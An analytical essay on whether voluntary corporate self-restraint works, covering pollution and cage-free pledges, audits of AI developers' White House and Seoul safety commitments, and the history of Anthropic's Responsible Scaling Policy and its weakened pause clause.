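King and Lenox also found that firms outside Responsible Care began to improve faster once it started. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, compared with about 2 for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by turning public attention to the firms that had not joined. But non-members also had other reasons to clean up. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the government had recently begun to publish every plant's toxic emissions.

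If the programme did push outsiders to improve, a comparison of members with non-members counts that improvement, its main benefit, against it. Suppose a company makes a pledge and cuts its pollution by 20 percent, and its rivals follow its example and cut theirs by 20 percent too. The difference between them is zero, so a researcher would conclude that the pledge had no effect, although it had changed the whole industry. Studies of this type can show whether a pledge changed the company that made it more than it changed others, but they are poorly suited to measuring how far its effects spread.

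### Cage-free pledges in 44 countries

Comparing whole countries avoids part of this problem. Mendez and Peacock (2023), in *The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards*, collected figures for 44 countries from 2006 to 2018 on cage-free egg pledges, laws against cages, outbreaks of bird flu and the share of hens kept outside cages. That share covers every hen in the country, whoever buys her eggs. If one supermarket gave up caged eggs and a rival bought them instead, the share would not change. If rivals copied the supermarket, the share would rise by more than the supermarket's own purchases could explain. The study is a rare test that allows for both replacement and spread, at least within a country's borders. Individual companies made the pledges, although campaigners often pushed several competitors at once.

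Each additional pledge raised the share of cage-free hens by an estimated 0.035 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.06). At that rate, the 16 pledges that Canadian food companies made in 2017 would have raised the share by 0.56 percentage points, or nearly 147,000 hens.

Companies may also make pledges because farmers are already abandoning cages. Mendez and Peacock tested whether this reverse causation had distorted their estimate of the pledges' effect by using campaigners' public pressure on companies to predict the number of pledges. They found no sign that it had.

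The choice of statistical model matters more. The preferred model accounts for the limits on a share, which can't go below zero or above 100 percent. In that model, a law against cages adds 0.04 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The result is nearly the reverse in two simpler linear models. There, a law adds 5.2 points, while a pledge adds 0.014, which could easily be chance.

| Model | Effect of one more pledge | Effect of a law against cages |
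|---|---|---|
| Preferred (nonlinear) | 0.035 points | 0.04 points (not significant) |
| Linear | 0.014 points (not significant) | 5.2 points |

Mendez and Peacock give statistical reasons for their choice and say they have moderate confidence in the findings. Still, it is surprising that a legal ban would do little more than one company's promise. Most of the laws in the data came from European countries that introduced them in the same year, so the study had few separate chances to observe a law's effect. It is safer to conclude that pledges probably helped a little than that they rivalled legislation.

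In the United States, the effects of pledges are hard to separate from those of laws. Nearly 500 companies operating there had made pledges by 2022. At 0.035 percentage points each, the average across 44 countries, these would explain a rise of about 17 points, less than half of the increase in the cage-free share since 2015. That average may not fit the American market, and in an older model by Sarek, which Mendez and Peacock cite, pledges account for 2 to 10 points up to 2018. In 2015, as American pledges began to multiply, California also brought in rules that affected egg producers throughout the country. According to Faunalytics, ten states have now banned cages for laying hens or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens.

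The study's data end in 2018, well before most of the pledges came due, so the eventual effect may be larger than the study found. But Rethink Priorities, the research group that employed both Mendez and Peacock, discloses a connection with The Humane League, which runs campaigns for these pledges. Mendez and Peacock did register their analysis plan in advance and list their departures from it.

### Pressure from outside

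In a 2008 meta-analysis, Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled earlier evaluations of voluntary environmental programmes, covering more than 30,000 firms. Firms outside the programmes improved their environmental performance 7.7 percent more than participants did. The gap was 24 percent for programmes in which participants monitored themselves.

A larger and newer meta-analysis, *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024), combined 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that programmes with stricter internal rules improved their participants' environmental performance more. An average across all programmes, such as the 7.7 percent, therefore mixes strict programmes with lax ones and may describe neither kind well.

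Pooling studies also can't remove a flaw they share. Matisoff (2015), in *Sources of specification errors in the assessment of voluntary environmental programs*, argues that the usual methods for dealing with self-selection may remove some of the real effect along with the bias. For example, if a programme worked by getting senior managers to pay attention to pollution, a researcher who compared only firms with equally attentive managers would find no effect.

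In a 2010 study, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined when a company's commitment to regulate itself is more than symbolic. They looked at American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to police themselves under an EPA policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment, and less likely to if they had a poor record of obeying the law.

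Frequent inspection by regulators made an industry's promises more reliable, but promises that companies made to escape a particular penalty tended to be less reliable. Smith & Wesson's agreement, signed under threat of lawsuits, fits this pattern, although the boycott would probably have ended the agreement anyway. The finding about poor compliers weakens the case that self-regulation will reform the worst companies.

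Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, reviewed research from several countries and found that the measured effects of voluntary programmes were mostly small. The better results depended on a background threat of regulation and on pressure from communities. If so, part of the apparent success of voluntary restraint is due to regulators.

#### A broad review of voluntary schemes

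The Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB), a British conservation charity, looked for a more general success rate. Its report, *Using Regulation as a Last Resort* (McCarthy and Morling, 2015), assessed more than 150 voluntary schemes from many countries and industries. According to Sustain's *RSPB finds voluntary alternatives to regulation are limited*, the sample extended beyond environmental schemes to include a British agreement on health labels for alcohol and a hygiene rating scheme for restaurants. More than 80 percent of the schemes performed poorly on at least one measure.

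*Voluntary schemes not an alternative to regulation* (Howe, 2015) reports that a scheme could do badly by setting an easy target, missing its target or attracting few participants. The 80 percent figure counts schemes that did badly on at least one of these measures, so it is not a failure rate. If schemes had a 42 percent chance of doing poorly on each of three unrelated measures, about 80 percent would do poorly on at least one. A scheme could also meet its target only because the target was so low, and most of the schemes had set fairly unambitious ones.

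The sample was not drawn at random from all the voluntary schemes that companies and governments have started, and no complete list of them exists. Schemes that faded away unnoticed are probably under-represented. The RSPB also campaigns for environmental law and published the review while the British government was treating regulation as a last resort. It had an interest in finding that the alternatives do badly, though academics from three universities reviewed a draft. The review is useful mainly for how it sorts failures, such as low participation, which leaves the companies that do take part at a disadvantage.

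### Whether voluntary action brings law closer or holds it off

Some companies restrain themselves to avoid regulation. In a 2019 summary for Stanford GSB, the political economist Neil Malhotra describes this as a signal to citizens, activists and politicians that the industry is already solving the problem and that burdensome rules are unnecessary. If the signal works, companies could keep and widely copy a pledge that still leaves the public worse off than the law it prevented would have.

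Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether voluntary programmes by companies reduce demand for government regulation. They ran experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials, the groups that usually demand or write environmental rules. Hearing about a voluntary programme made all three groups less inclined to seek regulation, even though the programmes were fairly modest and the government regulations under discussion were much stricter. In a 2017 version of the paper, Malhotra and colleagues report that this happened only when nearly all the companies in an industry took part.

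That condition implies that one company acting alone is unlikely to reduce the pressure on its industry, because people can see that its competitors are carrying on as before. But when restraint spreads in a weak form, it makes a stronger law less likely, and a researcher who counted spread as a success would miss this harm.

The experiments measured attitudes, but legislators respond to more than attitudes. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* gives a theoretical reason to expect delay in practice too. In its model, when companies can regulate themselves, society saves some of the cost of administering rules, but improvements come later because each side has an incentive to wait for the other to act.

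Other experiments found the opposite effect on public opinion. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) describes two studies in which news that companies had changed their practices could increase support for legislation, depending on people's political views. The two sets of results may be compatible, because Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules much stricter than what companies were doing, while the 2019 studies asked about laws requiring the same practice. A voluntary step may make it easier to pass a law that copies it and harder to pass one that goes further.

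This would fit the cases in which lawmakers modeled a law on a voluntary practice, as some recently did with AI developers' safety frameworks. Open Philanthropy's *Cage-Free Reforms* similarly suggests that once companies have converted their egg supply, they may stop defending cages and support a law that binds everyone. Open Philanthropy has made more than 70 grants for this work, so it is an interested party, but the mechanism doesn't depend on goodwill, because companies that have already paid for a change have a commercial reason to want their competitors to pay as well.

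Canned tuna is a favourable example. In April 1990 Heinz, which owned the StarKist brand, announced that it would stop selling tuna caught by methods that killed dolphins. Its two largest American competitors made the same promise that day, and in November Congress set a legal standard for labelling tuna "dolphin safe". Mendez and Peacock cite a case study that attributes the pledges to a consumer boycott and environmental campaigning, and they think the pledges may have led to regulation. However, American law had limited the killing of dolphins by tuna boats since 1972, so Congress already knew about the problem before Heinz's pledge. The boycott also threatened Heinz's competitors, which may explain their same-day pledges better than Heinz's example does.

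## Audits of commitments that AI developers made jointly

In 2023 and 2024, governments persuaded groups of AI developers to sign shared lists of safety promises, first at the White House and then at a summit in Seoul. The lists of signatories are public, so an auditor can check every company that signed, including those that nobody has written about since. This avoids the worst of the selection problem, though the audit still leaves out companies that never signed.

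### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities and labelling AI-generated images. None of them required a company to give up a product.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each one, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored all 480 items separately and agreed on 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

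The average score was about 53 percent, or 52 percent in the abstract of the conference version. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores varied as widely between commitments as between companies.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
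| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Test models by trying to make them misbehave | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% |

#### Why silence counted as zero

A company earned a point only if the researchers found public evidence that it had done what the indicator described. Unpublished work therefore scored zero, as it does in Global Canopy's assessment of deforestation pledges.

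Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting was a promise to publish. A company that publishes nothing breaks that promise, so the 64 percent is a fair estimate of how far companies kept it. On the other seven, counting silence as zero may make companies look worse than they are.

The bias is probably greatest for model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model, so a company with good defences has a reason to keep those defences secret. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on the commitment to protect weights. (One of the paper's tables gives Palantir full marks, which would raise the average to 23 percent, but the text lists Palantir among the zeros.) Some signatories hardly develop models and may have had few weights to protect. Still, at least one company had published evidence on each of the three security indicators,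 so companies could safely disclose something.

Other scoring rules also raised companies' scores. Half of the 16 companies made no audio or image models and automatically received all four points for labelling such content. Leaving those points out lowers the overall average to about 50 percent. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

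The companies judged their own compliance more generously than the researchers did. Meta, for example, said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure.

The average score of 53 percent also doesn't measure how many companies kept their word. That share is zero if keeping it means meeting all 30 indicators, and 56 percent (nine of 16) if it means meeting at least half.

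The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better. The evidence ends three weeks before President Biden left office, so the scores cover only how companies behaved while the administration that had asked for the commitments was still in office.

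### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set in advance. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies had joined by 7 February 2025, bringing the total to 20.

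The research organisation METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks the frameworks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) found that 12 companies had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. That is 60 percent of the signatories, ten months after the deadline.

Two of the other eight are partial cases. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM summarised its existing practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Counting both would raise the rate to 70 percent. The remaining six were 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out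 that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, but the other five of the eight came from four countries.

Inflection is hard to classify because Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024, two months before the summit. It is debatable whether a company that has stopped trying to build the most advanced models breaks its commitment by not publishing a policy for them.

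The companies that joined the pledge later did not improve its success rate. Two of those four had published a framework, compared with ten of the original 16 (63 percent). Late additions could improve the rate if they had already done what the pledge required.

METR's December 2025 count appears to be the latest complete one. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, checked seven of the signatories in June 2026 and found that Z.ai and Mistral had still not published a framework. Mistral may have an unpublished one, because it has signed the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which requires companies to give their frameworks to regulators.

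#### Publishing a framework and obeying it

In the Seoul text, 20 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model that was too dangerous, but a company could publish a framework that left out part of that promise. METR found conditions for halting a model's release in nine of the 12 published frameworks and conditions for halting its development in eight. Only six of the 20 companies had written down both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

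Even those conditions may be hard to enforce. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

The researchers acknowledge that these standards are demanding for a young industry. But a company that copied the best practices found across the 12 frameworks would have scored 54 percent, so inexperience explains only part of the shortfall. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. The frameworks often didn't make clear who would make the final decision.

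A company that says only that it may consider pausing training can keep training without breaking its word, so counting broken promises could favour the companies that promised least.

Outsiders know even less about whether companies follow their frameworks in practice. The Future of Life Institute classed Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. It based this at least partly on the companies' own survey answers.

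A California law now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation, and the law gives companies a reason to keep their wording vague.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine companies, including two that did not sign the Seoul commitments. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas up to 3 June 2026, using public documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, choosing their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

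| Company | Signed in Seoul | Published a framework | Grade for framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− | D− |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F |

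Not disclosing information can lower a company's grade here too. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company does little or only discloses little. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the edition where it stopped answering the survey, and the grades do not show how much of the fall was due to that.

#### Whether the institute's campaigning affects the grades

The institute is not neutral. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in 2025 a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company has endorsed that statement and whether it answered the institute's survey. These probably had little effect on the results, since Z.ai, the only company whose chief executive had signed the statement, also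 answered the survey but received a D−.

The choice of experts matters more. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several members of the panel share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. A panel less worried about catastrophe would probably have given higher grades for the same evidence, particularly on plans for controlling superhuman AI, where no company scored above a D+.

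Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly and let customers add their own safety controls. This may explain some of Mistral's low marks, but not why it has not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

#### The weakened promises to pause

The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a danger limit. This finding depends less on the experts' opinions than the grades do, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the frameworks.

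Anthropic replaced its commitment with one that depends partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safeguards in response to the risk from other companies' models, if it says so publicly, does not increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still protects people better than those companies do. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backslid.

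A reviewer also said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But Anthropic cannot have started the trend, because OpenAI published its revised framework in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic weakened its own. Google DeepMind and Meta issued new versions of their frameworks two months after Anthropic's change, but the timing alone does not show that they were following Anthropic.

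METR counted the same OpenAI document as a framework that contains conditions for halting development and release. Both descriptions are right, because METR recorded whether a framework had such conditions, while the institute's reviewers considered how firmly those conditions bound the company. The six companies with both kinds of condition in METR's count are the four that the institute criticises, plus G42 and Microsoft, which the institute's index does not cover.

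All four companies backed down, but the cases are not independent if companies make their restraint depend on their competitors', because one retreat gives the others a reason to follow. Four companies that had each backed down for separate reasons would be stronger evidence.

### What the audits leave unmeasured

| | White House audit | Seoul count | July 2026 index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 20 | 9 |
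| What earns credit | Public evidence of an action | A published framework | Experts' approval of policies and conduct |
| Latest evidence | December 2024 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
| Result | 53% of points | 12 of 20 companies | Grades from F to C+ |
| Main weakness | Misses work done in private | Ignores quality and obedience | Depends on who the experts are |

The audits broadly agree about which companies do best, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ahead of Meta in both the White House scores and the 2026 index. They disagree about how good the leaders are. Anthropic met 80 percent of the White House indicators, but Stelling and colleagues gave its framework only 34 percent, and the institute gave the company a C+. This disagreement matters little to someone choosing between developers, but a great deal to anyone who wants a single success rate. The agreement on rankings is weaker evidence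 than it looks, because the institute used the indicators and evidence that Stelling's organisation, SaferAI, had developed for judging frameworks.

None of these figures measures unilateral restraint, because rivals signed the same promises. Most of the promises also committed companies to extra work, such as testing and reporting, rather than to restraint. Keeping the Seoul promise not to build or release a model that is too dangerous could require a company to give up far more, but nobody has checked whether any company reached the point at which it should have stopped. The institute's finding about pause pledges is the most relevant, but it covers what companies have written, not what they did when a model became dangerous.

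It is also unclear what the companies would have done without the commitments. All 16 White House signatories earned the point for reporting their models' capabilities, which any company selling a product has a reason to do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, Google DeepMind by only four days, so the summit's commitments cannot have caused them to publish. Of the other 17 signatories, nine (53 percent) had published a framework.

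If METR's count rises, the Seoul commitments may have little to do with it. A company that missed the voluntary deadline in 2025 and publishes a framework in 2027 may simply be following California's law or the EU's code.

Comparing signatories with similar companies that did not sign would help, as it did for the chemical industry, but the 2026 index allows only a very rough comparison. Of the four companies without a framework, the two that signed in Seoul, Z.ai and Mistral, scored 0.88 and 0.33 on the institute's scale. The two that did not sign, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, scored 0.87 and 0.47. These scores show no visible effect of signing, but four companies are far too few to rule one out.

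Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify whether they are acting differently than they would have without it. Such reports would make a company's silence easier to interpret. They would be less reliable as evidence that the commitment caused a change, because a company would be tempted to credit it with changes already planned.

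## Case histories of AI developers' own restraint, 2018 to 2026

Since 2018, several AI developers have limited themselves without waiting for their rivals to do the same. These cases test the replacement argument better than joint pledges do. The best-documented is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework. Admirers and critics of unilateral restraint both cite it, and can do so accurately.

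### The pause clause of 2023

In the first version of the policy, dated 19 September 2023, Anthropic sorted AI models into safety levels based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. It placed its own Claude 2, and probably its rivals' best models, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it completed half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Each higher level required stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights.

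Under the pause clause, Anthropic promised to stop building more capable models, or to delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet the safeguards for the level they had reached. It would test a model after each fourfold increase in the computing power used to train it, counting better methods as extra computing power. It set the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the computing power at which it expected real danger. A model that narrowly avoided a warning would therefore be only about two-thirds of the way to that point at the next test. If a warning came before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to stop training until it either put them in place or showed that the test was overcautious.

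Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which existing customers would keep the models they had. In a footnote, it rejected the excuse that other companies' models were just as dangerous. It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments.

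Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, described the promise to pause as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy the company was adopting unilaterally.

### How the framework spread

OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic recalls that both did so "within a few months", which is accurate for OpenAI, but Google DeepMind took eight. By March 2026 eleven other companies had frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

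Anthropic deserves only part of the credit. It based the policy on an idea that the researcher Paul Christiano and the non-profit now called METR were developing, and acknowledged their help in the text. The British government was asking for policies of this kind that same autumn, ahead of its first AI safety summit. The other nine followers published their frameworks only after the request for them at the Seoul summit. Anthropic's example probably made that request easier to meet by giving companies a document to copy, but it is hard to say how many would have copied it without the request.

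Dario Amodei describes another way for practices to spread in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says that "almost without fail" those companies then become much more interested in that practice. This is plausible, because AI developers compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But a chief executive is more likely to hear about the practices that rivals took up than about those they ignored, and Amodei lists neither. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), adds that recruits may name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other company about what matters to applicants.

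Lawmakers then made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York followed with its RAISE Act in December. Companies that follow the European Union's July 2025 code of practice, which explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act, also need a framework. Williams and Freund agree with Anthropic that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for all three.

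Legislators were less willing to adopt the pause clause. California's law leaves each company to decide when, if ever, it would stop. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The EU's code comes closest to the original promise. Companies that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by criteria they write themselves.

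### Version 3.0

Anthropic had loosened parts of the policy before 2026. In October 2024, it reported several small breaches, including a round of tests that finished three days late, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It also dropped the sixfold safety margin because it could not measure the margin reliably. Williams and Freund point out in a footnote that the same revision widened the exception for competitors. If another developer had passed or was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could now lower its own safeguards while pressing the US government to act.

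In May 2025, Anthropic put its level 3 safeguards into effect for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the security standard for that level to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the main danger at level 3 came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, which was more likely than an employee stealing the model. The explanation is reasonable, but narrowing the standard just before the release made it easier for the company to meet.

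#### What was removed and what replaced it

Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0, of 24 February 2026. The company no longer promised to pause if it could not keep the risks of its models acceptable. It had committed to securing future models against most state-backed hackers, but now recommended that level of security to the whole industry instead. It kept every safeguard it already had in place.

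Anthropic also dropped a threshold that it was close to reaching. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its newest model had not crossed this threshold, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. It published a report on the model's risks anyway. The new threshold is much higher. A model now has to be able to replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or help double the pace of AI progress.

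Anthropic replaced the old commitments with two kinds of document. A "Frontier Safety Roadmap" lists goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but does not regard as binding. A "Risk Report", due every three to six months, sets out the dangers of Anthropic's models and why the company thinks the benefits justify them. The table uses the text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to compare the first version with version 3.4, of July 2026.

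| | September 2023 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall short | Pause training or delay release | Report the risk and explain the decision |
| If rivals' models are just as dangerous | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | May count in favour of going ahead, if the board and an oversight trust approve |
| Safeguards for the next level | Fixed before training continues | Public goals, which the company may revise |
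| Paying for a pause | Finances managed to allow one | No promise |

Anthropic has carried out the new commitments so far. It published Risk Reports in February and August 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company also met a goal for finding weaknesses in its own safeguards almost three months early, but the company chose the goal and judged the result.

#### The company's reasons

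Anthropic's main reason was the replacement argument. It added that a developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

A second reason was that the thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than expected. By 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that they were clearly safe, but passing did not prove that they were dangerous. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. In 2023 the company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act. Now it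 had no clear crossing to show them, and the federal government was more interested in economic growth than in safety rules.

The third reason was that some safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND had described a level of security that could stop the most capable state hackers, and said nobody could currently achieve it.

The evidence about vague thresholds justifies the change better than the argument about competitors does. Anthropic could not have known in 2023 what it later learned about testing, but it already knew about competitors and had written in a footnote that they were no excuse.

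#### The conditions concerning competitors

Anthropic kept three commitments that depend on its rivals. The first two apply to models above the new, higher threshold.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety matches or exceeds theirs. If one competitor introduces a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

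These conditions do not cover a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the situation the replacement argument describes. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, although it says it would "strongly consider" doing so. The situations the conditions do cover will also be hard to recognise, because developers keep their unreleased models secret.

The company revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. In version 3.1, it stated explicitly that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. In version 3.4, it clarified that the research threshold would not count as crossed if AI was greatly speeding up research but other obstacles kept overall progress constant.

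#### A broken promise or a correction

For years, Anthropic's leaders cited the promise to pause as evidence that the company would resist market pressure, according to a *TIME* passage quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. Such a promise is valuable only if it holds when it becomes hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it as that moment approached. Williams and Freund think the company let people believe the promise was more binding than it was. They also worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

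Yet Williams and Freund, who disliked the new policy at first, came to favor it. They think Anthropic had three choices: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, or openly withdraw the promise. They prefer the last. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered costly safeguards or a pause. They had also doubted that the company would ever pause.

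How serious the breach looks depends partly on which version people relied on. Those who joined or defended the company because of the 2023 text have good reason to feel misled, because that text ruled out the argument Anthropic later used, though anyone who had read the 2024 text closely had been warned. Anthropic may never have broken its word in the narrow sense, since there is no public evidence that it trained a model past a threshold without the required safeguards. It changed the promise before it came due, as Mars and H&M did with theirs. Whether or not that counts as breaking its word, Anthropic weakened the pause clause after 29 months, which is what matters for the count.

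#### One policy, two results

Someone could accurately cite Anthropic's published framework as either a success or a failure of self-restraint. Other companies copied the framework and lawmakers then required it, but Anthropic withdrew its pause clause before the clause was ever tested.

A researcher who enters each policy as a single case has to choose one outcome for it. Entering each promise separately avoids this and also shows a likely reason the outcomes differ. Writing a framework takes little more than staff time, whereas a developer that pauses could lose its lead. The level 3 safeguards fall somewhere in between, and Anthropic says that some other companies now use similar filters to block help with biological weapons.

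### Three earlier episodes

#### Google and weapons

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June it published AI principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

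Google's competitors did not show the same restraint. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over much of the work on Maven, while Amazon and Microsoft competed for the cloud contract and defended working with the armed forces. In February 2025 Google removed the promise from its principles. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained the change by saying that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

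Google kept the promise for more than six years, although critics thought its cloud contract with the Israeli government came close to breaking it. No American law has replaced the promise. Of all the AI episodes with a known ending, this one best fits the replacement argument, because rivals took the work and Google eventually gave competition as a reason for returning to it.

#### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. It released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

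The delay cost OpenAI little money, since it had no plan to sell the model, but it gave others an opportunity to release their own version. In August, six months into the delay, two graduate students at Brown University released a copy of the full model that anyone could download for free. They estimated that reproducing the model would cost about $50,000 in computing.

OpenAI kept to its plan to release GPT-2 in stages. It is less clear whether the practice spread. Several developers later withheld their models' weights. OpenAI did so with GPT-3 in 2020, but by then it was selling access to the model and had a commercial reason to keep the weights private. The lack of misuse doesn't show whether the caution was worthwhile, because it is consistent with the delay having worked and with the delay having been unnecessary.

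#### Facial recognition

After the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, IBM announced on 8 June that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition. On 10 June Amazon suspended police use of its system for a year, and on 11 June Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a national law governed it.

The protests put pressure on all three companies at once, much as the dolphin boycott had on the tuna companies, so IBM's example may not have been what led the other two to act within three days. The three companies also gave up little. IBM earned hardly any revenue from facial recognition, and Microsoft said that it had not been selling the technology to the police. Companies for which police forces were important customers, such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI, kept selling to them.

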